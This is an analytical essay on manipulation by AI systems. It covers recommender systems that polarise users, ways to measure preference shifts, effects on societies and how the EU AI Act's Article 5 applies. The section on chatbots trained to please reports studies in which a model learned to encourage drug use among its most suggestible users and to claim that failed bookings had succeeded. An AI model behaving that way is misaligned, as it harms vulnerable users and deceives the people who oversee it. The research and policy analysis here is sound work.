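Deception requires more than an intention to influence. As Carroll and colleagues explain, researchers generally agree that a deceiver intends to cause a belief the deceiver thinks is false. In a causal model, an investigator would then test the other person's belief as the outcome, but would also have to establish what the system takes to be true. This is fairly easy when a booking program has just received an error message, but much harder when a chatbot gives its opinion on immigration.

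A language model's utility and view of the world are hard to inspect, so Ward and colleagues also give a behavioural test, which checks whether the system changes what it does when the outcome is already guaranteed. They told GPT-4 to make a user say "banana", and it began hinting at a long yellow fruit. It stopped hinting if the user had already said "banana" but continued if the user had said "apple".

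The test can wrongly indicate intent. GPT-4 translated French instructions for making the explosive C-4, then refused when the user added that he already knew how to make it. The test would imply that GPT-4 had intended to teach him, but the extra sentence may have alerted the model to what it was translating. An investigator who changed the wording of a chatbot's instructions could easily make the same mistake.

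### User tampering

In *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems*, Kasirzadeh and Evans (2021) trace the routes by which a recommendation can earn a reward, rather than asking what the system intends. The state, S, is the system's record of recent behaviour; the action, A, is the recommendation; and the reward, R, is the payoff from a click. They add θ (theta) for the user's real interests and opinions, which the system never observes directly.

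The example of two students, Alice and Bob, illustrates θ. Both have clicked the same three articles about student politics, Alice because she is interested in politics and Bob because his friends are in the photographs. The system has identical records for them, but Alice is more likely to click an article about federal politics.

A recommendation can earn a reward by two routes:

- A → S → R: the system shows a post that the user already likes, and the user clicks.
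- A → θ → S → R: the system shows a post that changes the user's interests, and the user clicks more later.

User tampering is "learnable" if the system can raise its expected reward through the route through θ. The system "exploits" user tampering if, in at least one situation, it makes a different recommendation from the one it would have learned to make if posts could not affect later preferences. In that case, the provocative post in the click example would bring only 0.4 + 0.5 = 0.9 clicks, and the two-step system would pick the neutral post. It actually picks the provocative one, so it exploits user tampering.

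Kasirzadeh and Evans tested whether a standard learning algorithm would do this. It recommended 30 posts in a row to simulated users, drawn from left-wing, centrist and right-wing sources. A "strong left" user, for example, began with a 40 per cent chance of clicking a left-wing post and a 10 per cent chance of clicking either of the others. Drawing on studies of social media, the researchers made partisan users more likely to click posts from their own side each time they saw one from the other.

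The algorithm spent roughly the first quarter of each session identifying a left-wing user's politics. In the second quarter it mostly showed right-wing posts, although the user seldom clicked them, and in the second half it switched to left-wing posts, which the user now clicked more often. It did the reverse with right-wing users. Centrists, whom it could not polarise, mostly got what they already liked. A much simpler program, which recommended posts at random for the first ten and then stuck to the user's favourite source, earned similar rewards, so avoiding the tampering would have meant little loss of reward.

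The simulation is good evidence that an ordinary algorithm will find this route if it exists. But the researchers wrote the polarising effect into the simulated users, so the simulation is no evidence that real users respond this way, and only experiments on real feeds can settle whether they do.

### Changed compared with what?

To say how far a system has changed someone, an investigator needs a baseline, meaning an estimate of how that person's preferences would have developed otherwise. Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, turn this into a formula. They represent the item a user chooses at step t as a list of numbers, xₜ, and the user's preferences at that step as another list, uₜ. Multiplying the lists entry by entry and adding up the results, written xₜ · uₜ, gives the user's engagement with the item.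 If bₜ stands for the preferences the user would have had under the baseline, the shift is

D = Σₜ E[xₜ · uₜ − xₜ · bₜ]

where E is the expected value and Σₜ means adding up over all the steps. D is large if users engage heavily with items that would have meant little to them otherwise.

The researchers judged the systems' choices against two baselines, the preferences users began with and the preferences they would have developed with a random feed. They call the latter "natural preference shifts". In their simulation, a long-term planner got more engagement than a one-step system, but its choices scored much worse against both baselines. When the researchers also rewarded the planner for choices that suited the baseline preferences, engagement fell somewhat, but its choices scored far better against both baselines.

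| Score for the items users chose | One-step system | Long-term planner | Planner trained with baselines |
|---|---|---|---|
| By current preferences (engagement) | 5.71 | 7.49 | 5.28 |
| By initial preferences | 1.99 | −0.08 | 6.21 |
| By random-feed preferences | 2.01 | −1.09 | 4.57 |

These users were simulated too, and the researchers deliberately chose a setting in which shifting preferences would pay.

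The choice of baseline can decide whether a system is found to manipulate people. In the click example, the provoked user clicks the second post with probability 0.8, which is 0.3 higher than for a user who saw a neutral post first. If the baseline is instead a random feed and half the platform's posts are provocative, the average user would click the second post with probability 0.65, and the shift is 0.15. If the baseline is a chronological feed and four out of five of the user's friends' posts are provocative, the probability is 0.74 and the shift is only 0.06. The measured influence differs by a factor of five, although the feed has done the same thing in each case. A company free to choose its own baseline would presumably choose the chronological feed, because it gives the smallest shift.

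The baseline is also not necessarily good for people. Carroll and colleagues (2023) ask what should happen if users would have become more polarised without the recommender. A feed that calmed them down would count as a departure from their natural development. Researchers also cannot use old platform data to establish what users were like before the feed influenced them. *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (2026) explains that a system that underestimates someone's interest in a subject rarely shows them that subject, so it collects few of the clicks that would correct the mistake.

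Choosing a different objective for the system may not solve the problem. In their 2024 paper, Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives, partly through the example of a man who doesn't want to see conspiracy theories but would come to want them if he did. He rates the first exposure at −100 and each later one at +100. The total of his ratings becomes positive at the third exposure, so a system that maximises his satisfaction as he rates it at each moment makes him a conspiracy theorist. Holding the system to his initial preferences would protect him, but it would also keep a man who already believed in conspiracies from ever leaving them behind.

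The strictest of the eight objectives permits influence only if every version of the person that the system could produce would rate the result at least as highly as doing nothing. In this case, only doing nothing meets that standard. Each of the eight objectives either allows influence that people would object to or is too cautious to be practical.

A newer proposal, *Constructive Alignment* (2026), would limit how far a person's preferences can shift, both in total and in any single step, measured against a reference system. It acknowledges that the right reference system depends on culture and on a person's stage of development. Regulators could still set one by rule, or require companies to report results against several, as long as they accept that the choice is partly political. In a randomised experiment, the control group serves as the reference, but the result shows only the effect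 compared with whatever that group did instead.

### Chatbots trained to please

Developers can train chatbots on their users' ratings, which are free and plentiful. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, tested what a chatbot might learn from such training. They repeatedly trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that already had safety training, on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from other language models simulating users. They did not instruct it to manipulate anyone.

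Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds. In therapy-style conversations, some users wanted encouragement to take drugs or steal and rated the chatbot highly if it agreed, so it learned to encourage them. In another setting, the chatbot's attempts to book tickets failed with an error that the user could not see. Users disliked hearing about errors, so the chatbot learned to say the booking had gone through.

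In the most worrying result, only 2 per cent of the users in the therapy conversations rewarded harmful replies, yet the model learned to recognise these users from background information and encourage them, while treating the rest properly. An inspector who sampled a few dozen conversations could easily miss this behaviour. Standard tests for toxicity and sycophancy (telling people what they want to hear) showed no difference from the original model.

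The researchers' remedies worked only partly. Adding ordinary safety examples, up to three quarters of the training data, improved the model's scores on standard tests but did little to reduce the harm in the therapy conversations. When a second model removed harmful conversations before training, the chatbot in the booking task stopped lying about successful bookings but learned to talk users out of their trips instead, for example by raising doubts about the weather in New York.

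Williams and colleagues did not test real users, partly because doing so would have been unethical, and they designed the ratings so that harmful replies earned high ratings. They argue that the results matter as long as a small minority of real users would rate replies this way, which seems likely. They also trained over only one or two turns of conversation, because training over as many as ten was unstable, so the experiment provides little evidence about slow, long-term manipulation.

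Competition for an audience can have a similar effect. El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, trained two small models to win over simulated customers, voters and social media users. The training raised rates of false product claims, disinformation, populist rhetoric and encouragement of unsafe behaviour in 18 of 20 comparisons, even though the models had instructions to stay truthful.

The reported 188.6 per cent increase in disinformation in social media posts was a rise from 1.7 to 4.8 per cent of one model's posts. The other model's rate fell from 7.8 to 5.5 per cent under the same training method. Real people preferred one trained model's sales pitches to the original model's in 56 per cent of 925 comparisons, so the gain in persuasiveness was not limited to the simulation.

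Commercial chatbots are trained less crudely, often with a preference model, which scores replies by how good people would probably find them. For *Who's in Charge?* (2026), researchers generated many replies with Claude Sonnet 4.5, an Anthropic model, and checked which ones a preference model scored highest. The preference model sometimes favoured a reply that could disempower the user over one that would not, though less strongly than raw user ratings would suggest. The prompts were artificial, but the result suggests that standard training weakens the incentive without removing it.

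### What "built to manipulate" can mean

On the narrowest reading, a system is built to manipulate only if somebody at the company wanted it to. That reading covers the operator with the secret referendum instruction but not the provocative feed or the therapy chatbot. It would also give companies an incentive not to look too closely at what their systems had learned.

A much broader reading would cover any system trained with rewards for influencing people. *Responsible Personalisation* (2026), a paper on robots, leans this way. It argues that designers who make engagement or compliance a goal put influence ahead of the user's interest before anyone has used the product, and that the danger may then lie in the measure of success itself.

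But this reading covers too much. Carroll and colleagues mention software that orders maths exercises so that pupils learn more. It is meant to change what pupils believe and has an incentive to do so, and it would also fail the test for user tampering. Klenk's idea that manipulators are indifferent to reasons helps to distinguish this software from the feed. The software is rewarded when pupils answer correctly, which usually means they have understood something. The feed gets the same reward for a click whether the user has learned something or become angry.

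Between these readings, *Strengthening the EU AI Act* (2023) interprets "purposefully manipulative" techniques in terms of incentives, intent and covertness. A system would qualify if it manipulated people systematically to cause an outcome, rather than by chance. That could cover the therapy chatbot, but not a feed that spreads political hatred as a side effect. This is one reason for a law to refer to effects as well, as the EU's "objective or effect" wording does.

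What the developer knew also matters. The philosopher Marcia Baron argues that a person can manipulate others without being aware of intending to, if they are set on a goal and reckless about how they reach it. Carroll and colleagues cite this as a view about people, but it also fits a company that trains a chatbot on user ratings, knows that such training can teach it to manipulate, and releases it without checking how it treats the most suggestible users. "Built to manipulate" should probably cover a system that learned manipulative methods because training rewarded them, if its developer knew of the risk or should have tested for it. Developers could then defend themselves by showing that they had tested carefully and found nothing, but lack of intent would not excuse those who had never tested.

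## When does influence on many people become manipulation of a society?

A chatbot that encouraged its most suggestible users to take drugs would be manipulating people, but even with a million users it would not obviously be manipulating a society. Four features might make the difference: the number of people reached, the total change produced, a common source pushing in one direction, and damage to something only a group has, such as mutual trust, a fair election or a shared body of facts. They often occur together, but each can occur alone:

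- Thousands of unrelated online shops copy the same fake countdown timer ("offer ends in ten minutes"). Fifty million shoppers see one and nearly all of them ignore it.
- Unconnected fraudsters phone 20,000 pensioners and talk half of them out of their savings. That changes what 10,000 people do, as many as an advert that reaches 10 million and sways one in a thousand.
- A hotel's chatbot secretly steers all 200 guests towards a restaurant that belongs to the owner's brother.
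- On election day, a few pranksters who have never met and share no politics use cloned voices to trick a dozen officials into closing polling stations early. Almost nobody was deceived, but nobody can trust the result.

Only the last of these looks like harm to a society, and it is closer to election fraud than to mass manipulation. A regulator could reasonably use reach to decide which systems to inspect, since it is the easiest feature to count, but reach measures attempts rather than results. By definition, societal manipulation needs both a common source and either a shift in the population or collective damage. The source matters partly because a regulator can order it to stop. Ordinary laws on fraud and advertising can deal with the shops and the fraudsters one by one.

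None of the four features separates manipulation from persuasion. An honest public broadcaster could reach everybody and change many minds. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) does not distinguish the two. It treats a significant change of opinion as a sign of successful "persuasion and manipulation", and infers a risk of society-wide manipulation from how often models cause one. For example, it reports a success rate of 98.8 per cent for Gemini-3-Pro. That figure measures the model's performance in test dialogues, but not how many such conversations would take place outside the test or who would be arguing the other side.

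### How small effects add up

Suppose 10 million voters are evenly split between A and B, and a secretly slanted service persuades 100,000 of them, or 1 per cent, to switch from B to A. A then wins by 5.1 million to 4.9 million, a margin of 200,000, because each switch takes a vote from B and adds one to A. If the service instead brings out 100,000 supporters of A who would have stayed at home, the margin is only 100,000, because B loses no votes.

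Nobody can identify the voters who switched, and those voters can probably all give reasons for their choice. The 1-point shift would also be hard to detect in an ordinary experiment, because with 1,000 people in each group, chance alone often produces a difference of 2 points. The shift may also be a net figure, with 3 per cent moving towards A and 2 per cent moving away.

*Digital public health interventions at scale* (Athey, Grabarz and colleagues, 2023) pooled 819 randomised experiments on Facebook and Instagram adverts about COVID-19 vaccines. The adverts, run by 174 health organisations in 2020 and 2021, raised the share of favourable survey answers by 0.55 percentage points, from a baseline of 55.7 per cent. They reached 2.1 billion people, so this tiny effect means they influenced about 11.6 million, at a cost of $3.41 per person influenced.

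Hardly any of the organisations could have seen this in their own results. The average experiment had 1,861 responses and could reliably detect only effects of at least about 6 points, more than ten times the true average. Ninety-nine of the 819 experiments found an effect by a fairly lenient statistical standard, but about 82 would have met that standard by chance even if none of the adverts had any effect.

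The philosopher Thomas Christiano's definition of "objective wrongful manipulation" allows for such low odds. In *Algorithms, Manipulation, and Democracy* (2021), he describes someone setting in motion a process that exploits flaws in people's reasoning. The process targets many people impersonally and may succeed with only a few, which is enough if the "harvest" justifies the effort. Christiano excludes people who had every chance to avoid the manipulation and were simply reckless, a condition that would be very hard to check for 100,000 unidentified voters.

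### When the sums go wrong

Multiplying a small effect by a large population assumes that nobody is pushing back. *Lies, Damned Lies, and Distributional Language Statistics* (2024) raises the possibility that AI content made for both sides of an argument will simply cancel out. Evidence from American television supports part of this. Spenkuch and Toniatti (2018), in *Political Advertising and Election Results*, compared neighbouring counties in the same state that belonged to different television markets and so saw different numbers of presidential adverts. When the average citizen saw about 22 more adverts for one candidate than for the other, that candidate's lead grew by about half a percentage point. Among 10 million voters, that is a margin of 50,000. Had the other side matched the extra adverts, the estimate implies no change. (Much of the effect seems to have come from who turned out,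 so the 200,000 in the example above would be the wrong multiplier here.)

But campaigns that cancel out in the average can still change the spread of opinion. Suppose half the population places itself at 40 on a scale from left to right, and the other half at 60. One campaign moves the first group to 30 and its rival moves the second to 70. The average is still 50, but the distance between the groups has doubled. A single persuader might even want to divide people this way. *Polarization by Design* (2025) presents a theoretical model in which elites choose how divided a society should be. Whenever they pay to influence opinion, they increase polarisation, and they do so faster when persuasion is cheaper. The model contains no data on whether real elites behave this way.

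Two opposing dishonest campaigns can leave voters misinformed even if their effects on the vote cancel out. If candidate A's supporters invent a scandal about candidate B and B's supporters invent one about A, the vote may come out the same, but voters now believe two false stories. *Mass manipulation* (2026), by Michael Ignatieff in the Dublin Review of Books, quotes the philosophers Avishai Margalit and Assaf Sharon as saying that digital manipulation follows "the logic of contamination rather than that of competition".

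Effects also fade. Spenkuch and Toniatti describe an earlier experiment by Gerber and colleagues, who randomised the timing of a television campaign across 18 Texas markets before the 2006 election for governor. The adverts had a sizeable effect on attitudes, but it almost vanished within one to two weeks. If an effect halves every week, the 100,000 converts shrink to 6,250 after four weeks. A short burst of manipulation in spring would then have almost no effect on an autumn election, though a service that people use every day could keep renewing the effect.

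Each further campaign aimed at the same people persuades fewer of them. If only 2 per cent of the 10 million are open to persuasion and each campaign wins over half of those who remain, the first converts 100,000, the second 50,000 and the third 25,000. The total never passes 200,000, however many campaigns follow. Campaigns often reach the same people. The 376 vaccination campaigns reached nearly 13 million people each on average. Their audiences add up to about 4.9 billion, more than double the 2.1 billion different people they reached.

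Adding up a message's effects on its recipients can underestimate its total effect, because people talk to one another. Athey and colleagues cite an experiment in West Bengal in which a video sent by text message affected COVID-related outcomes among neighbours who had never received it.

Reaching people is a further obstacle. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in the *International AI Safety Report*, point out that distributing content often costs more than producing it. A popular assistant is an exception, since its audience comes to it. Linch (2026), in *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings*, judges that AI persuasion has much less reach and impact in the real world than laboratory results suggest.

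### What a group can lose

Some damage would not show up in a test of any one person. A theorem about majorities, proved by the French mathematician Condorcet in 1785, illustrates this. If 1,001 people vote independently on a yes-or-no question of fact, and each has a 52 per cent chance of being right, the majority has about a 90 per cent chance of being right, because individual mistakes tend to cancel. If they all instead take their answer from one assistant that is right 70 per cent of the time, each voter is more likely to be right, but the majority's chance falls to 70 per cent. This is because everyone now makes the same mistakes, and whoever controls the assistant can choose what those mistakes are.

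This is a loss of collective autonomy, a population's ability to form opinions through its members' own reasoning and argument without one party steering the outcome. Real voters share newspapers and friends, so they are never fully independent, and the true loss would be smaller than in the example.

A second kind of loss concerns power. Republican political philosophers (unrelated to the American party) such as Philip Pettit say that people are dominated if somebody can interfere with them at will, even if that person never does. Their usual example is a slave with a kindly master. In *Captive Minds*, Margalit and Sharon extend this idea to manipulation, which they consider as great a threat to freedom as coercion. According to Ignatieff, they think most of what passes for consent in a democracy is acquiescence, and they want governments to treat public discourse as a public good on a par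 with fair elections and independent courts. Ignatieff asks whether anyone's will could be as independent as this ideal requires, given how much the people we love and admire influence us. His objection to a ban on influence in general is fair, but it is weaker against one company's power over millions of strangers.

Christiano worries most about inequality. Most citizens have little time, money or energy for politics, and those with the least are the easiest to manipulate, while others can afford both the tools of manipulation and the education to resist them. Measuring only the average effect would miss this. An average shift of 1 point could mean that everybody moved 1 point, or that the fifth of people with the least time to follow the news moved 5 points and the rest did not move. The vote changes by the same amount in both cases, but in the second, one group is regularly serving another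 group's aims.

### Measuring cohesion and collective autonomy

Researchers often measure affective polarisation, or dislike of political opponents as people, on a warmth scale from 0 to 100. If a party's supporters rate it 75 on average and its rival 25, the gap is 50. This gap can mislead, because if the scores fall to 60 and 20, it narrows to 40 even though people now like their opponents less.

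A rise in polarisation may also be justified. If one party starts jailing journalists, its opponents have good reason to think worse of its supporters, and society would not be healthier if their feelings stayed as warm as before. So a rise in polarisation is at most a reason to look for manipulation. An investigator would still need to show that a particular system caused it, and by what method.

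Surveys of trust have a similar weakness. Researchers typically ask respondents whether most people can be trusted, or how much confidence they have in the courts, the press or the election authority. Trust ought to fall after a newspaper exposes a corrupt judge. It may stay high where the state controls the news, and some respondents will be afraid to answer honestly. Bengio and colleagues list the erosion of public trust in information systems among the possible harms of manipulative AI content, but survey figures alone cannot separate the effects of the content from those of publicity about it. An influence operation that fooled nobody could still make people suspicious of one another once newspapers reported it.

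Diversity of views is easy to put into a number. If pᵢ is the share of people who hold position i, the chance that two people picked at random disagree is

1 − Σᵢ pᵢ²

If four positions each have 25 per cent support, the chance that two randomly chosen people hold different positions is 0.75. If one position grows to 85 per cent and the others shrink to 5 per cent each, the chance drops to 0.27. The number does not show why people came to agree. Good evidence has led nearly everyone to accept that smoking causes cancer. Manipulation can also produce agreement, as when Russian state media, in Ignatieff's example, present the invasion of Ukraine as a distant "special military operation". Disagreement does not prove that people formed their views independently either, because a network of fake accounts can make a debate look livelier than it is.

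The same formula works for sources, with pᵢ as the share of people who rely mainly on source i. Ten equally popular newspapers score 0.9, and a single universal assistant scores 0. But ten newspapers might have one owner, and ten chatbots might run on the same model, so an investigator has to count the parties that can change the content rather than counting brands.

Counting sources this way measures domination more closely than the opinion surveys do, because it captures power that may not have been used yet. A regulator could also estimate how far opinion would move if one operator changed its system's instructions. The regulator would need to know what share of the population uses the system and how much slanted output moves the average user, which has to be measured in experiments.

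### Three cases

| | State vaccination campaign | National soft-drink campaign | Dominant assistant with a slight hidden slant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Many people reached | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Large total change | Yes | Possibly | Possibly |
| Common source, one direction | Yes | Yes, but rivals advertise too | Yes, often with no rival present |
| Damage to something collective | Not if it is honest | Unlikely | Likely |
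| Manipulative method | Not if it is open and accurate | Sometimes | Yes, if the slant is deliberate |

The vaccination campaign has the first three features, but most people would still not want to ban it. The adverts that Athey and colleagues studied had their largest effect on people's knowledge of how to get vaccinated, which rose by 1.23 points, and had no detectable average effect on willingness. That looks more like informing people than bypassing their reasoning. A ministry that hid known side effects would be manipulating the public even if the campaign saved lives. *Artificial Intelligence and the New Science of Culture* (2026) warns that AI optimised to promote vaccines could inadvertently reshape attitudes to medical authority and scientific expertise, a change that a count of vaccinations would not show.

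Commercial adverts may move more people than health campaigns do. Athey and colleagues compare their result, a rise of about 1 per cent over the baseline, with an earlier analysis of 2,892 brand-advertising experiments that found a rise in intention to buy of about 10 per cent. But persuading a nation to drink more cola does not damage its ability to govern itself, and the rival brand can reply. A tobacco industry campaign to convince the public that scientists still disagreed about cancer would be judged differently, because it would damage shared facts that people need when they vote on health policy.

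The assistant is the hardest case because it affects each user so little. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (2026) found that covert persuasion by a chatbot moved attitudes to a universal basic income by 0.034 standard deviations. If opinions follow a bell curve and everyone above the midpoint votes yes, that shift would change the yes vote among users by about 1.4 percentage points. If 6 million of the 10 million voters use the assistant, its slant would convert about 81,000 of them and move the margin by roughly 160,000, enough to reverse a result of 50.7 to 49.3. "Little effect" is a fair description of the change in each participant, but a change that small across many users could still decide a close referendum.

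This estimate is probably high for most elections. The researchers picked basic income because they expected people's views on it to be easy to change, and voters who have supported a party for decades would presumably shift less. Journalists and campaigners would also be making their own arguments to the same voters outside the chat, although they could not counter a slant they did not know about.

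A company with a neutral assistant would still have the power to slant it. *Lies, Damned Lies, and Distributional Language Statistics* mentions the possibility that companies will sell control over their assistants' biases to the highest bidder, much as search engines sell advertising. On the republican view, the company dominates users even before any sale. A ban on manipulation would apply only once the company used its power, so anyone who objects to the power itself would need other remedies, such as competition between assistants or outside inspection of their hidden instructions.

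## What does the law already prohibit?

Among existing laws, the European Union's AI Act comes closest to banning manipulation by AI. Article 5(1)(a) prohibits harmful manipulation and deception throughout the EU. It applies to companies that supply AI systems and organisations that use them. A company that breaks it can be fined up to €35 million or 7 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. Systems used purely for defence or national security are exempt, so the Act does not cover an army's influence operations.

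In the European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices* (2025), officials divide the prohibition into four conditions, which must all hold at once:

- Someone puts an AI system on the EU market, puts it into service or uses it.
- The system uses subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques.
- The techniques materially distort people's behaviour, or aim to. They appreciably impair people's ability to make an informed decision, which leads them to a decision they would not otherwise have made.
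- The distorted behaviour causes somebody significant harm, or is reasonably likely to.

Investigators also need a plausible causal link from the technique to the distortion, and from the distortion to the harm. The guidelines are not binding, because only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively, but the Commission wrote them for the authorities that enforce it. The Commission tells those authorities to interpret the prohibitions narrowly, partly because breaches carry the Act's highest fines.

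### Which techniques count

Subliminal techniques include images that flash past too quickly to notice and words masked by other sounds. The European Commission also includes misdirection, where a system draws attention to some content so that people miss the rest. Deceptive techniques present false or misleading information. The Act does not define the broadest group, purposefully manipulative techniques. The Commission interprets these as techniques that are designed, or objectively aim, to influence people in a way that undermines their autonomy, typically by exploiting a cognitive bias or a difficult situation.

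According to the Act's preamble, the prohibition also protects people who realise that a system is influencing them but cannot control or resist it. It could therefore cover a companion chatbot that pleads with a lonely user whenever he tries to log off, although this would not be manipulation under Susser and colleagues' definition, which requires the influence to be hidden.

The European Commission does not read "purposefully" as requiring that anyone intended to manipulate people. The prohibition also covers a system that picks up manipulative techniques from its training data, or because human ratings reward them. The Commission cites Carroll and colleagues' 2023 paper on this point. The distortion of behaviour does not have to be intended either, though intent is enough to meet that condition. The chatbot that learned to encourage drug use among its most suggestible simulated users would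 be a strong candidate for prohibition if a company released it to real users.

Developers have a defence if the manipulation is "merely incidental" and they took suitable precautions wherever significant harm was likely, because the Commission does not then consider the technique purposeful. It makes a similar allowance for hallucinations, the false statements that language models produce without anyone intending them. The developer should have warned users and built in safeguards, and should not offer the system for sensitive fields such as health, education and elections.

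Lawful persuasion, as the European Commission describes it, may appeal to emotions as well as reason, but the system is open about its objectives, gives relevant and accurate information, and helps people evaluate what they hear. Manipulation is mostly covert. Consent can also matter. For example, a language course that uses subliminal cues is not manipulative if the learners know about them and freely agree. Compliance with other laws, such as data protection law, also counts in a company's favour.

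The Commission adds that manipulators often benefit at the target's expense, while persuasion benefits both sides. This distinction may help in judging salesmen, but it is little use in politics, because every party gains from the votes it wins, whether by fair argument or trickery, and voters disagree about which party serves their interests.

### When behaviour is distorted

The test for distortion comes from EU consumer law, which prohibits misleading or aggressive practices that are likely to make an average consumer buy something she would not otherwise have bought. This consumer is reasonably well informed, observant and careful. Under the AI Act, the European Commission wants investigators to ask how a technique would affect an average member of the group that the system targets. Authorities need enough evidence that the technique is capable of distorting behaviour. Because the consumer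 test is not statistical, they do not have to show that some percentage of people would give in, or wait until anybody has.

The average person is a poor standard for judging a system that treats each user differently. A chatbot that manipulates only 2 per cent of its users does not manipulate the average user. The Commission allows for this by letting authorities consider specific individuals where the manipulation is highly personalised or harms a particular vulnerable group.

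A technique is prohibited only if it substantially reduces people's ability to make informed decisions, which the Commission takes to include their ability to form opinions and beliefs. In one of the Commission's examples, a wellbeing chatbot is meant to keep people healthy but exploits some users' weaknesses and gets them to exercise excessively, without rest or water. If some users will predictably follow that advice and might have a heart attack, and the company has not taken precautions, the chatbot is illegal even though the company meant well.

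### What counts as significant harm

The Act does not define significant harm either. The European Commission names four main types, which are physical, psychological, financial and economic. Its examples include a chatbot that encourages suicide, a companion app that makes users dangerously dependent on it, and a chatbot that sells fraudulent products. To judge significance, authorities should consider:

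- how severe the harm is, including any combination of different types
- its context, and the cumulative effect of repeated actions
- how intense it is and how many people it affects
- whether those people are especially vulnerable, as children are
- how long it lasts and whether it can be reversed.

Much manipulation falls below this threshold. The Commission would permit a therapeutic chatbot that uses subliminal techniques to help people stop smoking, because the discomfort is temporary and the health benefits outweigh it. It would also permit a companion chatbot with human-like features that keep users talking, as long as users do not become unhealthily attached. In El-Sayed and colleagues' terms, the Act prohibits process harm only if it leads to a serious outcome harm. People who think manipulation is wrong in itself will find this too weak.

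The causal link depends mainly on whether the company could reasonably have foreseen the harm and what it did to prevent it. The company is not responsible for harm from causes outside its control, such as when a user becomes depressed because of events in his own life that the company could not have known about.

Article 5(1)(b) of the EU AI Act gives extra protection to people who are vulnerable because of their age, a disability or a specific social or economic situation, such as extreme poverty. An authority must show that a system exploited the vulnerability, distorted the person's behaviour and caused or was likely to cause significant harm. It does not have to show that the system impaired the person's ability to make an informed decision. The European Commission gives the example of a toy that rewards children for climbing furniture and handling sharp objects. Loneliness does not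 qualify as a vulnerability here, because anyone can be lonely, but a system that exploits it may still break Article 5(1)(a).

### An assistant that secretly favours one party

Suppose 20 million people in the EU use an assistant they believe is neutral. Before an election, its developer secretly tunes it to favour one party. The assistant never lies, but if someone asks about housing, it mentions the homes the party built and the money its rival wasted, and leaves out the homes the rival built and the money the party wasted.

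The technique would probably meet the Act's conditions. The assistant hides its objective, so it does not fit the European Commission's description of persuasion, and selecting facts to hide others looks like misdirection. The Commission also cites a Court of Justice ruling in a consumer case that accurate information can mislead if its presentation distorts the consumer's decision. Newspapers also select facts, as the developer might point out, but they do not usually tell readers they are neutral while following a secret instruction from the owner, and readers could fairly complain if they did.

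Distortion is harder to establish. In the eight-week experiment on covert persuasion, the average shift was equivalent to about 1.4 votes in every 100. The same shift here would change more than a quarter of a million votes if every user voted. That could decide an election, but the developer would call it a minor influence, since nearly everyone else would vote as they had planned. An authority could answer that the test is not statistical. It could also argue that no user made an informed decision, because the Commission thinks an informed decision includes understanding how the system might affect one's behaviour. The secret instruction would also help the authority, as evidence of an objective to distort behaviour. A court could plausibly decide either way.

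The case would probably fail for lack of significant harm. A person who votes for a different party has not been injured or lost money, and may feel well. Some voters may end up poorer under the government they helped to elect, but an authority that counted this as harm would be judging the party's programme. In paragraph 91 of its guidelines, the European Commission defines significant harm in terms of health and financial or economic interests, and adds that the individual effects should be "always material and significant in each case". On that reading, each changed vote is a separate effect that falls short of significant harm, however many votes change.

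The authority could rely on other passages. In paragraph 86, the Commission accepts that "broader societal harms" can compound individual harms. It lists the number of people affected as a criterion in paragraph 92, and in paragraph 93 it recommends considering "systemic, indirect adverse impacts" as well as direct ones. Article 5(1)(a) mentions harm to a "group of persons" and does not limit harm to health and money. Protecting democracy is one of the Act's stated aims. The Commission also includes elections in its list of sensitive fields, where it thinks serious harmful consequences are likely.

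These passages probably aren't enough, because each seems to start from harm that individuals have already suffered. For example, if a chatbot tricked 20 million people into paying €2 each for a worthless service, the total loss would be €40 million, but no single loss would be material. The natural way to reconcile the paragraphs is to say that scale can make a moderate harm significant but cannot replace individual harm altogether. The instruction to interpret the prohibitions narrowly also favours the developer. A court is free to disagree with the Commission, and might well if a hidden slant had visibly changed the result of a national election.

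Societal harm is much easier to bring under the Act once it leads to violence. The European Commission's examples involving vulnerable people and those around them include a chatbot that feeds misinformation or hate speech to disadvantaged groups, which could polarise society and lead to injuries and deaths. An assistant that drove supporters of rival parties to attack one another would cause a kind of harm the Act covers, but an assistant that quietly determined who governed them might not.

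Consumer law has no threshold of significant harm, so it prohibits traders from misleading people even about something as minor as a cheap kettle, but it covers only commercial decisions. The AI Act covers political decisions but requires significant harm. Voters therefore have less protection from manipulation than shoppers, unless the manipulation makes them ill, injures them or costs them money.

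### The critics and the Commission's review

Legislators have answered part of the early criticism. The Commission's 2021 draft prohibited subliminal techniques but not manipulative or deceptive techniques in general, and the harm had to be physical or psychological. Tegan Cohen's 2023 example of paid cigarette placements on social media showed the weakness of this approach, because only the advertiser's intention is hidden. In the final text, legislators added purposefully manipulative and deceptive techniques, so a hidden intention can now count. They also mentioned effects alongside objectives and extended the prohibition to harm suffered by groups. Cohen also argued that a rule should not depend too heavily on the opinion of whoever applies it, and this criticism still applies to words like "appreciably" and "significant".

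The definition in *Strengthening the EU AI Act* covers only covert influence, but the Commission's guidelines also cover open influence that people cannot resist.

Some critics have since asked for more bans. The Commission must review the list of prohibitions every year, but it missed the August 2025 deadline for its first review, according to *AI Act’s bans, high-risk use cases first review expected in April* (Bertuzzi, 2026). It finished that review in May 2026. The *Report adopted pursuant to Article 112(1) of Regulation (EU) 2024/1689* (European Commission, 2026) records that 547 companies, organisations and individuals responded to a consultation, and slightly more than 10 per cent of them proposed new prohibitions. One suggestion was to ban AI-generated personas used for political messaging, but the Commission decided that this did not appear to meet the threshold for a prohibition.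 Several respondents also raised addictive design and dark patterns (interfaces that trick or pressure people into choices). The Commission thought existing law already covered the worst cases, but promised to keep watching these practices.

Officials also reviewed 3,791 incidents reported between January 2024 and May 2025 in a database run by the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries. A significant number involved political disinformation campaigns, largely using deepfakes (realistic fake videos or images). The European Commission said that Article 5 might cover some of the systems involved if all its conditions were met, and that labelling rules and other EU laws dealt with part of the problem. It listed the subject for further monitoring and did not recommend a new ban.

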